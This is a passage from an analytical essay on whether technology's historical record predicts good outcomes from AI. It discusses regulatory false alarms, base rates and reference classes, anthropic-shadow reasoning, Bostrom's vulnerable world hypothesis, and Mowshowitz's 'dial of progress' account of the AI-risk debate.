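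In the other two cases, officials feared a disease and responded with too much technology. After a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people got the vaccine before it became clear there was no epidemic, and the programme itself caused some deaths. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a blight to ruin much of the harvest, but the blight turned out to be mild.

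Four out of 88 is not strong enough evidence for Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced." Their sample consists of allegations, so it can't show what share of all regulations were needless. It also leaves out products that people never developed because they expected trouble from regulators, since nobody writes articles about those.

The strict definition also affects how cases are classified. A small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Health agencies went on recommending it, so Hansen and Tickner file the case under unregulated alarms. That is reasonable in a study of regulators, but the case would be one of the first examples in a study of public bias, which is what Barnett was talking about.

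The result could also change as the 32 unsettled cases are resolved. If all of them proved harmless, the count would rise from four to 36. One of these cases is mobile phones, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

The original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), proposed the definition and examined the proclaimed false alarms. As soon as it appeared, *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), in the same journal, called the exercise an excellent idea but objected that it used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real." The table in the later chapter gives this objection some support, since it lists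 monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards the flavouring as generally safe.

Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored. The agency's case histories can't establish that, because its editors chose cases in which people had ignored a warning. A fair comparison would put a list of alleged missed dangers through an equally strict test.

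People have also repeatedly feared what new media do to the young. In "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. People later had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

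Orben describes the pattern as a cycle. A new technology becomes popular with young people and adults grow alarmed. Politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they have good evidence, a newer technology arrives and everyone turns to that. The radio scare looks quaint now, which helps Barnett's case. But Orben's complaint is that this cycle produces poor evidence, and poor evidence can't show whether a technology is harmful.

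Barnett is probably right about some technologies, since people seem quick to fear new entertainments and things that go into their children's bodies. But they were much too relaxed about leaded petrol and asbestos, which were cheap and useful and did their damage slowly. A general bias against new things would not explain both reactions, and it is hard to tell from these examples which mistake is more common.

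### Who received the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept that people today are far better off than their ancestors, but deny that technology brought this about by itself. Many economists expect better machines to raise wages, because a worker who produces more is worth more to an employer. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that this works only if the machine makes an additional worker more useful, for example by creating new tasks. A machine that just replaces people can raise output while wages stagnate. Even when workers become more valuable, employers may keep most of the gain unless they have to compete for staff or bargain with them.

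Their main example is the British Industrial Revolution. From roughly the 1780s to the 1840s, factory output kept growing, but ordinary workers' pay barely rose, and many worked longer hours in filthy towns. Wages grew strongly only later in the century, when railways and new industries were creating jobs for people with new skills, and workers were forming unions and winning the vote. Economic historians still argue about how flat early wages were, but few doubt that the gains reached workers late.

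If this is right, some of the credit that people give to technology belongs to trade unions and electoral reform. Anyone who concludes from technology's favourable record that the next technology will benefit most people is therefore assuming that workers will again have the power to claim a share of the gains.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work at Oxford, worries about institutions for a different reason. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he argues that progress often stalls because institutions stop new ideas from spreading, not because people run out of ideas. He told Pethokoukis in *Why progress stops* that inventing something new and exploiting it on a large scale need to be organized differently. Invention does best where many people can try different approaches, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, while mass production does well under central direction.

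The Soviet Union was good at expanding existing kinds of production but bad at developing new technologies. Its economy grew quickly for about four decades, largely through heavy industry, because officials could compare one factory's output with another's. They had no similar way to judge anything really new. An aircraft engineer whose idea the Red Army rejected could take it to perhaps two or three other places. In the United States, one well-known investment firm turned Google down in 1999, but this didn't stop Google because there were plenty of other investors.

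Frey sees signs of the same trouble today. In his account, American productivity surged for only about ten years after the web arrived, and since then large companies have protected themselves by lobbying and by buying promising rivals to shut them down. In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he said that barriers meant to slow technology may well end up serving an established firm, which then keeps them in place for a long time. But he also credits American competition law with helping new industries, and he admits that he can't fully explain why computers and the internet have done so little for productivity.

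Acemoglu and Johnson want society to steer innovation towards uses that help workers. Frey gives a reason to doubt that this is easy. He regrets some inventions, but thinks we often can't identify them until people have invested in them and put them to use. His example on the podcast was Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seed.

### Good by which standard?

The cotton gin made cotton much cheaper, and cheap clothing benefited many people. It also made cotton growing profitable across the American South, where planters used slave labour. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790, shortly before Eli Whitney built the gin, and nearly four million in 1860. Whether the gin did good overall depends on more than how much money people made and saved.

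Judged by total human welfare, technology as a whole has been good, and this conclusion is fairly secure. The gains in survival are so large that they would outweigh the four harms even if higher incomes added nothing to welfare. Income probably does add something. Frey puts the correlation between income and people's reported life satisfaction at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But this is a raw correlation, and it doesn't prove that getting richer made anyone more satisfied.

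Someone who cares mainly about distribution will ask who was harmed. Miners and builders breathed the asbestos, and warming will do much of its damage in poor countries that burned little of the fuel. Almost every technology, including the power loom and the car, makes some group worse off, so hardly any would count as good if no group could lose by it. A more plausible standard gives extra weight to the people who are worst off, and by that standard the record still looks good. The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty has fallen from about three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth now. Jones and Summers point out that China and India have gained from innovations in richer countries, although usually after a delay.

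Farmed animals are the strongest objection to the view that past technologies have been good on the whole. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive, most of them chickens. Vitamin supplements and antibiotics allowed farmers to keep huge flocks indoors, and selective breeding produced birds that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, often with painful leg problems. These methods made food cheaper, but if many of these lives are worse than no life at all, and a chicken's suffering counts for even a modest fraction of a person's, the harm to animals could exceed everything humans have gained from technology.

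## What does the past record predict about a new technology?

If past technologies have been good for people, it seems sensible to start from that record when predicting the next one. Forecasters call this the outside view. They set aside the details of the current case and ask how similar cases turned out. The similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome.

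*Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how Kahneman came across the idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known about these teams when he made his own guess, but it was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and no school ever used the book.

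Kahneman calls the accuracy of this forecast a fluke, but he defends the method of starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, taught the outside view in a one-hour course. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial in which people who took the course made somewhat better forecasts. The course also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outside view.

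### Which past cases count?

The method works only if the forecaster chooses a suitable reference class. Choosing one was easy for Kahneman, because other curriculum teams had done nearly the same job. It is harder for AI, because a forecaster could compare it with all technologies, new weapons, or the arrival of a more capable species, and each comparison would give a different forecast.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers his age die at a higher rate than average and marathon runners at a lower rate, and there may be no good figures for people who do both.

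Many philosophers treat this as a problem for frequentism, the theory that a probability is just a frequency in some class of cases. Alan Hájek of the Australian National University argues that rival theories have the same problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He thinks the accounts that seem to escape it don't make clear why anyone should act on a probability.

Hájek's partial solution is that a probability is always relative to some condition. The chance that AI turns out well given that it is a technology is then different from the chance given that it is a technology that may become more intelligent than its makers. The two numbers no longer contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that a person still has to decide which one to use.

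The insurer makes thousands of predictions and can check whether each group of customers dies at the predicted rate, while anyone predicting the effects of advanced AI has only one case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

A narrow reference class resembles the new case more closely than a broad one but contains fewer examples. The narrowest possible class contains only the new case, so it can't be used to predict anything. A broad class such as "technology" has plenty of examples, but its average is the right forecast only if you know nothing else about the invention. Kahneman compares this with guessing the height of a woman in New York. The city's average is a good guess until you learn that her son is the starting centre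 of his school basketball team.

### "Technology is good" as a rule of thumb

In his reply to Elmore, Barnett agreed that nobody can use "technology is good" as a premise to work out what will happen with AI. But he thought it was a reasonable rule of thumb, like "lying is bad." He thinks lying is usually but not always bad, so when he suspects that a lie might do some good, he uses the rule to remind himself that he needs strong evidence. He didn't think that grouping all lies together was a bucket error.

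Invented numbers can illustrate how much we can infer from such a rule. Suppose 95% of technologies turn out to be good, so the odds that a new one is good are 19 to 1. (Nobody has counted, and it isn't clear whether a smartphone should count as one technology or many.) Now suppose we learn something about the new technology that is ten times as likely to be true of a bad technology as of a good one. We then divide the odds by ten, following Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and the probability that the technology is good falls to about 66% (1.9 ÷ 2.9).

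So a fairly strong piece of evidence against the technology still leaves it more likely to be good than bad. A second, independent piece of the same strength would bring the probability down to 16%. But if only 80% of technologies were good, the first piece alone would cut the probability to 29%.

I think Barnett is right that the base rate affects the answer and that enough evidence can override it. But his argument leaves open how strong the evidence about AI is, which is where he and Elmore really differ. Barnett said he hadn't seen a good argument for expecting catastrophe when businesses face their usual incentives. Elmore thinks that creating a mind smarter than ours could be very different from anything people have done.

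### How often and how much

A rule of thumb that is usually right can still be bad to follow if its rare errors do enough harm. Imagine a society that invents a hundred technologies, of which 99 are worth +1 each and one is worth −200. "Technology is good" is right 99% of the time, but the total is 99 − 200, or −101, so the society would have been better off inventing nothing.

In the actual history of health and income, the gains so far have been much larger than the harms, unlike in the imaginary society. But if the bad technology came last, that society also had a perfect record until then. This is why Elmore told Barnett that her view of the whole category depended on tail risks.

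A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of a disaster in the next case at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n cases without one. After 100 harmless technologies, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, that the next one causes a disaster. It assumes that every possible level of risk was equally likely to begin with, which may be too pessimistic for most inventions.

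Another method avoids this assumption by finding the highest risk at which a perfect record would not be surprising. If each technology had a 3% chance of causing disaster, the chance of getting through 100 of them safely would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The upper bound on the risk per technology, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3%.

A bound of 3% sounds reassuring, but it isn't low enough for the imaginary society. If a good technology is worth +1 and a disaster costs 200, a new technology is a bad bet whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. The society would need about 600 harmless cases in a row before the upper bound fell that far. (How much risk people should accept in practice is a separate question.)

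Both calculations also assume that the next technology resembles the earlier ones, but many of the earlier ones may not be real tests. A butterfly hair clip could never have ended civilisation, so its record tells us almost nothing about a new kind of weapon. If only five past technologies could have caused a disaster on that scale, and none did, Laplace's rule would give a 14% chance for the sixth, with an upper bound of 45%. I wouldn't take these figures as serious estimates, because we know more about nuclear weapons than that they haven't destroyed us yet. But they show that the first calculation was reassuring mostly because it counted technologies that could never have caused such a disaster.

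### "The world has never ended before"

Elmore says people sometimes tell her, in effect, that the world has never ended before. She answers that this is largely false, because the world has ended for most species that came before us, and human civilisations have collapsed many times. She also considers the argument fallacious, because if the planet had been destroyed, nobody would be here to count it.

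The first answer is correct, but it justifies less worry than she suggests. Most species have died out, but a typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, so its chance of dying out in any century is about 1 in 10,000. When civilisations such as Rome's collapsed, many of their people survived, and people elsewhere carried on. These are good reasons to think that a society can fail, but weak evidence about human extinction in our lifetimes.

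Her second answer has a longer history. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered disasters such as a cosmic event that sterilises whole regions of space. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not prove that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common the disasters are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applied similar reasoning to the asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' era. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to human beings.

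*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that observers rarely survive. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, where life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Life survives on about 50 of the 500 planets that have an eruption, and on all 500 that don't. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or one in eleven, had an eruption. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

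*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies to people who point out that every past prediction of doom has failed. If one had come true, nobody would be left to notice, so we would see only failures even if such predictions were often reliable.

A commenter, Toby, objected with an example. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that he paints a blue tile red. People who still have a blue tile at the end will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But if you have counted the heads, you should estimate the bias from your count, because the tile's colour depends on the coin only through the number of heads. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point about imaginary observers who look at the colour of the sky.

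Thomas (2024) develops this objection most fully in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He thinks two effects cancel out. Among planets where life has survived, the past contains unusually few eruptions for any given level of risk. But life is also much more likely to survive where the risk is low, so survival is evidence of low risk. Anyone who corrects for the first effect and ignores the second will overestimate the risk.

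Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history from safety. She could have discovered that life there had died out, so when she finds that it has survived for a very long time, she reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows nearly everything Jill knows. The only important difference is that he couldn't have discovered his own extinction, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change what the evidence supports. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, we should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and he thinks this holds even if heads would have killed us.

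Thomas's argument rests partly on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know who they are, and he expects disagreement. But I find his case more convincing than the survivor argument. If he is right, Elmore's second answer fails, and the world's survival is evidence against some kinds of danger.

The past record is good evidence about natural dangers. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on our species' roughly 200,000 years of existence. We would be about a million times more likely to survive that long if the yearly risk of natural extinction were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000.

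The record is much shorter for dangers that people create. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If we treat each year as a separate test, the upper bound on the yearly risk that they destroy civilisation is about 3.6%. A risk that high would make disaster more likely than not within twenty years. The true figure may be far lower, but we can't tell that from survival alone. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no record. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of cosmic disasters another way, from the ages of planets, and concluded that such disasters sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. But they warned that this bound does not in general cover disasters that only technology makes possible. Thomas likewise observes that we have little evidence when the catastrophe would be of a new kind.

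### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the survivor argument, later gave a different reason not to trust a good record. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mostly by luck, because scientists usually can't tell what colour a ball is before they draw it.

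Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only a large organisation can do it. But physicists didn't know this until they had done the research. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people in the world.

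The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the way the world is governed changes. At present, states can't reliably prevent every small group from doing something terrible, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

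A long run of white balls is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The record limits how dangerous the next draw is likely to be, but the hypothesis is about all future draws. If each new technology had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, a civilisation that invented another thousand would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one.

Critics of the hypothesis object that technologies don't have fixed colours. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that has a vaccine. The physicist David Deutsch had already argued, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that nobody can foresee every danger, so a society's best protection is to keep gaining knowledge quickly. On that view, drawing white balls makes some of the remaining black ones less dangerous. This is a good objection to the image of the urn, but a society might still not develop the defence before someone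 develops the weapon.

Bostrom's possible remedies have been more controversial. He considers a world in which governments watch almost everyone almost all the time, so that they can stop anyone who starts to build a civilisation-ending weapon. Critics fear, and Bostrom acknowledges, that such a system could become a permanent tyranny, which might itself count as an existential catastrophe. That is a strong reason not to build the system, but it has no bearing on whether some possible technology would destroy civilisation by default.

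### Growing power for good and ill

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suggests that the danger from new technologies grows over time, whereas the urn makes every draw look equally dangerous. As people understand the world better, their technologies give individuals and small groups more power to change it. He pictures this as two curves that move apart, one for the good a small group can do and one for the harm.

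The harm is still limited. Nielsen mentions Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. It was a terrible crime, but it didn't threaten humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone, and in the 1980s and 1990s it tried to obtain weapons that could do so. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now.

Nielsen asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. A recipe for a deadly pandemic would be one example. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because people have been badly wrong about what is physically possible. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser during the Second World War who had taught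 physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." As Nielsen points out, it does sound absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry.

If this model is right, judging new technologies by the record of past ones makes us too optimistic. Most of that record comes from a time when small groups could do little damage, so it would look good whether or not a recipe for ruin was coming. It therefore provides little evidence about whether powerful technologies are safe.

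Nielsen believes that people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would speed this up. But he gives no detailed argument for this, and his curves are sketches, not measurements. He notes that people who share his worry tend to find such recipes instinctively plausible, while those who dismiss it tend not to. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of what may be hidden in nature, and that economists understand scarcity better. This may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right.

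He also accepts much of the criticism of fixed colours. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on what defences exist and the order in which people invent things. A missile shield, for example, would be more useful if it came before the missiles. He worries most about recipes that would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, such as self-replicating machines that anyone could make.

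### Why was progress good?

Paul Christiano, who became a prominent AI safety researcher, doubted the argument from the past nearly a decade before Elmore did. In 2014 he discussed the common argument that because progress has made life better and helped society deal with its problems, further progress should be very valuable. He accepted this for the next hundred years, or perhaps even the next five hundred. He thought most people underestimate how much they gain from economic growth, and he found it painful to argue on what looked like the other side.

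His objection concerns the more distant future. When we understand why two things have been correlated, he argued, we should use the explanation to predict whether the correlation will continue. Here, the explanation is that better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop more technology. But this can't go on forever. Christiano cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that if the economy grew at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10<sup>140</sup> times as much as modern society.

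Progress must therefore slow almost to a stop at some point, and people who live after that will be about equally well off whether the slowdown came early or late. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have had a much better nineteenth century, but after that, everything would just have happened a hundred years sooner. Distant generations depend more on humanity not ruining their prospects along the way. Faster progress gives people better tools for dealing with problems, but it also brings the problems sooner, and people create most of the really dangerous ones themselves. He concludes that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress.

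This objection is different from Elmore's, and it would hold even if every past technology had been good. It depends on caring a great deal about people who will live thousands of years from now. Someone who cares mainly about the living and their grandchildren could accept the whole argument and still want faster progress. Christiano himself thought that faster AI progress would hugely benefit the present generation.

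One reader replied that progress also protects us from dangers we don't create, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens. Christiano put the combined risk from these below 0.01% a year and thought it too small to matter much. The reader pointed out that 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. The arithmetic is right, but our species has survived for 200,000 years, which suggests that the risk of natural extinction is lower. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.0015% a year, or 1.5% over a thousand years.

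## Is there a single dial of progress?

Someone who decides that AI deserves separate treatment still has to decide whether to say so in public. In his essay on this second decision, Mowshowitz tries to explain why Cowen and Andreessen gave what he thought were weak replies to the warnings about AI.

His answer was the dial view, in which a single dial represents how much a society lets people do without permission, in housing and energy as much as in AI. When the dial goes up, people put up buildings, start companies and develop medicines, and some of them get hurt or lose their jobs. People don't find out what they have missed when it goes down, but life is safer and more familiar, and established interests do well.

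### The argument in steps

1. Restrictions across society move together. Permission to build a house, run a power line or test a drug tends to get easier or harder to obtain at the same time.
2. More freedom to build would be better almost everywhere.
3. The ideal policy would combine this freedom with a narrow exception for extinction risks, since progress is no use to dead people.
4. Public debate cannot carry such a complicated message.
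5. A public warning about AI therefore works as an argument against progress in general. It does harm elsewhere, and also within AI, where the new rules will protect established firms and obstruct everyday uses without stopping the dangerous ones.
6. People should therefore judge a public argument by its effect on the dial. Whether each point in it is accurate hardly matters.

A person who accepts all six steps can still want to reduce the risk of extinction, but will work on it quietly with officials and researchers who can handle the details.

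Mowshowitz inferred these steps from how Cowen and Andreessen argued, and said that if he had guessed wrong he wanted to know what was really going on. The description of his interview with Russ Roberts, EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), puts the idea more loosely. It attributes the shallowness of the debate to people assuming that everyone must be either for technological progress or against it. That assumption could be just a habit of thought, whereas the essay describes a tactic.

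Steps 1 and 5 need different evidence, because step 5 requires that a restriction on one technology make restrictions on others more likely. Restrictions can also move together because they have a common cause. In the 1970s, concern about the environment led to tighter rules on cars, dams and reactors at around the same time, and complaints about reactors need not have affected the rules for cars. If restrictions move together only in this way, a warning about AI will not harm housing.

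Step 4 also has to hold nearly all the time. Suppose that preventing an AI catastrophe would do 100 times as much good as a general slowdown would do harm. Suppose also that a public campaign would certainly cause the slowdown, but would have a 2% chance of also producing a narrow rule that prevents the catastrophe. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 100, or 2, against a harm of 1, so the campaign is worthwhile even though it would nearly always fail to produce the rule. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely would put the benefit far lower. But a person who takes the danger seriously can't justify silence just by saying that the public usually misses nuance.

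### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

Cowen's column on the extinction statement fits step 6 fairly well, since it is mostly about politics. More than 350 people signed the statement, according to Goudarzi (2023). Cowen noticed that the best-known signatories were concentrated on the American West Coast, and imagined a congressional chief of staff asking where the community bankers and car dealers were. He granted that people who build AI while fearing it have a legitimate defence, that someone less responsible might replace them, but he thought that having to explain this already meant they were losing. He also thought it was a mistake to link the cause to pandemics, for which the United States remained unprepared after more than a million deaths.

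Cowen never says in the column that restrictions on AI would spread to other technologies. His prediction that national security officials would take over the issue and speed AI up also doesn't fit the dial view, under which the statement's warning should have slowed things down. Cowen also agrees with those officials that America should dominate in AI, so by his own account the statement might have helped a cause he supports.

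Cowen's attitude has a simpler explanation that doesn't require any theory about housing permits. According to the description of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recorded before the statement came out, he thinks people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

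Andreessen comes closer to the dial view when he writes, about restrictions on speech, that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He accepts that every country bans some content, such as child pornography, but argues that once a system for restricting content exists, officials and pressure groups will keep demanding that it cover more. He saw this happen on social media and expects the same with what AI systems may say. He doesn't argue that restricting speech leads to restrictions on unrelated technologies such as power stations.

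He also supports the second half of step 5 by comparing AI regulation to alcohol prohibition, when sincere reformers, the "Baptists," campaigned for the ban and "Bootleggers" grew rich from it. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail after the 2008 financial crisis. But the big banks shaped the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and he says they are now much larger. If he is right, a rule meant to make AI safe may mostly protect a few large AI companies. This is a reason to be careful about any regulation, whether or not there is a single dial.

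Andreessen plainly wanted to influence policy. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington." But most people who write about policy want to influence it, and they usually believe what they write. A person can also sincerely want the dial at its maximum. Mowshowitz's example is the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machines to eventually replace biological humans and regards those machines as our descendants.

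### Only blunt messages

The best evidence for Mowshowitz's theory is an older argument between Cowen and Hanson about Covid. In *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed that if most people were going to catch the virus anyway, healthy volunteers should be able to catch a small dose deliberately. They would stay in isolation until they recovered. He said low doses of other viruses had cut death rates by a factor of 3 to 30.

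On 31 March 2020 Cowen told Hanson on Twitter that the proposal would amount in practice to letting the virus spread. Hanson asked whether merely allowing small groups to do this would lead governments to let the pandemic spread unchecked. Cowen said yes, because only blunt, fairly universal messages survive the political process. He repeated the point in *Why I do not favor variolation for Covid-19* (2020), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that a president can't tell everyone to hide, also announce that the country will expose its young people, and still expect a coherent response.

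In *Reply to Cowen On Variolation*, Hanson called this a "crazy standard," under which people could do only the few things that politicians had recently praised. That is an exaggeration, since Cowen had not proposed banning everything that presidents don't mention. But Hanson also complained, fairly, that Cowen gave no argument for his claim about blunt messages. The claim was the fifth of eight points in Cowen's post. Most of the others were practical, such as the shortage of medical staff and the lack of anywhere to put infected people, so Cowen had enough reasons to reject the plan without the claim about messages.

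Britain later ran something like a test. In March 2021, while England was still under a stay-at-home order, researchers in London began deliberately infecting healthy young volunteers with a tiny dose of the virus. About half of the 36 people exposed became infected, and none fell seriously ill. The government allowed this without muddling its message to everyone else. But the trial was small, and ministers didn't have to campaign on it. Hanson's plan would have needed many more volunteers and given opponents much more to object to.

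By October 2020 Cowen was again judging a proposal by its likely political consequences, this time a proposal to loosen restrictions. The Great Barrington Declaration called for people at low risk to live normally while others protected the vulnerable. Brad DeLong's slides *Tyler Cowen* (2020) quote Cowen's prediction that such a strategy would soon produce an "oppressive second lockdown," worse than the existing restrictions. He expected an attempt to turn the dial up to turn it down instead, so his reasoning doesn't always favor fewer restrictions.

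The slides also quote Cowen's advice to libertarians to accept that growing wealth and growing government sometimes come as "a package deal." Someone who thinks about politics this way would naturally doubt that an exception for AI could stay narrow. Mowshowitz's theory is therefore a reasonable guess about Cowen, but nothing Cowen wrote in 2023 confirms it, and there is even less evidence that it applies to Andreessen.

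### Mowshowitz's offer

Mowshowitz rejects steps 4 and 6 as they stand, but he thinks the dial partly exists. If he controlled it, he would turn it up as far as realistically possible, even if this sped up AI too. He admits that in some possible futures this would get everyone killed sooner. He would still do it because he thinks people in a prosperous society, with something to look forward to and room to experiment, would make better decisions about everything, including AI, and would feel freer to speak up when something was wrong.

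This is a surprising choice for someone who fears extinction, and he has no evidence that freer or richer societies take more care with dangerous inventions.

He would much rather have one dial for AI and another for everything else. He thinks people who want more progress defend AI so fiercely because they are losing most of their battles and see it as their last hope. If they could build houses and solar farms freely, they might be more willing to accept caution about AI.

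He therefore proposes several trades. One is an open discussion of how far the dial theory is true and what would change people's minds about it. This would do little harm to believers in the dial, because if they are right, the public will ignore such a nuanced discussion anyway. In another, people worried about AI would put less effort into reaching the general public and more into persuading insiders. In return, believers in the dial would privately help them with AI companies and government officials.

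The worried side could also ask for heavy spending on safety instead of a slowdown. Mowshowitz mentions Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, another should be spent on ensuring that it doesn't kill us. Mowshowitz concedes that this was far more than even Anthropic was spending, but points out that people already devote enormous resources to civilising one another.

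In the last trade, people who fear AI would campaign harder for progress in housing, transport, energy, immigration and medicine, and their opponents would shift their efforts to those subjects too. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk. Mowshowitz suggests that Cowen could politely decline to discuss it rather than dismiss it with bad arguments.

The discussion and the work on housing could go ahead without a formal bargain, because each side could start alone. A promise to avoid mass campaigns would be much harder to keep. Neither side has a leader who can bind the rest, and one reader of the essay warned that a popular movement against AI might appear whether or not the specialists wanted it, and would be cruder without their involvement. Elmore already campaigns publicly for a pause. The promise also has an unattractive side, because experts would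 be agreeing among themselves to keep a possible threat to everyone's life out of the mainstream.

### Wrong about AI or wrong about politics

Elmore's complaint and Mowshowitz's diagnosis are easy to confuse because both describe people who will not make an exception for AI. The technology bucket error is a mistake about the world, whereas the dial view is a belief about how other people will respond to an argument, so even someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can hold the dial view.

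Suppose an engineer in 1960 understands that nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations are different things. She refuses to sign a friend's petition against weapons tests, even though she agrees with all of it, because she expects frightened legislators to shut down power stations as well. She hasn't made a bucket error, so explaining the difference between bombs and reactors wouldn't change her mind. But she may have misjudged the legislators, and her friend could try to persuade her with examples of laws that stayed narrow.

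Elmore's remedy of thinking about AI itself would not help a believer in the dial either. It is hard for others to tell which kind of person they are dealing with, because both kinds will say in public that AI is just another technology. It may also become hard for the speakers themselves to tell, because people who repeat an argument for years because it is useful can end up believing it.

### Does the view make itself true?

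If only the effect of an argument matters, a false argument that works is as good as a true one. Mowshowitz understands that people who think the stakes are enormous can easily come to treat arguments as weapons. He asks them to stop anyway, because he thinks humanity can get through the arrival of AI only by finding solutions that are right in their details. His own side could also use the same reasoning to justify exaggerating the danger of AI whenever it helped, and listeners who noticed would have good reason to ignore everyone.

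The theory can also be too convenient, because it lets Mowshowitz explain why clever people disagree with him without considering whether they simply find his arguments unconvincing. He invites correction, which helps, but people who believe in the dial would have a reason to deny that belief in public, so their denials would do little to refute him.

Another objection is that the view may cause the situation it describes. If everyone who favours a narrow rule keeps quiet, legislators hear only from people who want sweeping restrictions and people who want none. Mowshowitz thinks something like this almost happened during Covid. Most of the debate was between people who always wanted to do more and people who wanted normal life back. But some people kept saying they supported a sensible version of a measure and opposed a stupid one, and he credits them with giving officials a reason to choose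 the sensible version.

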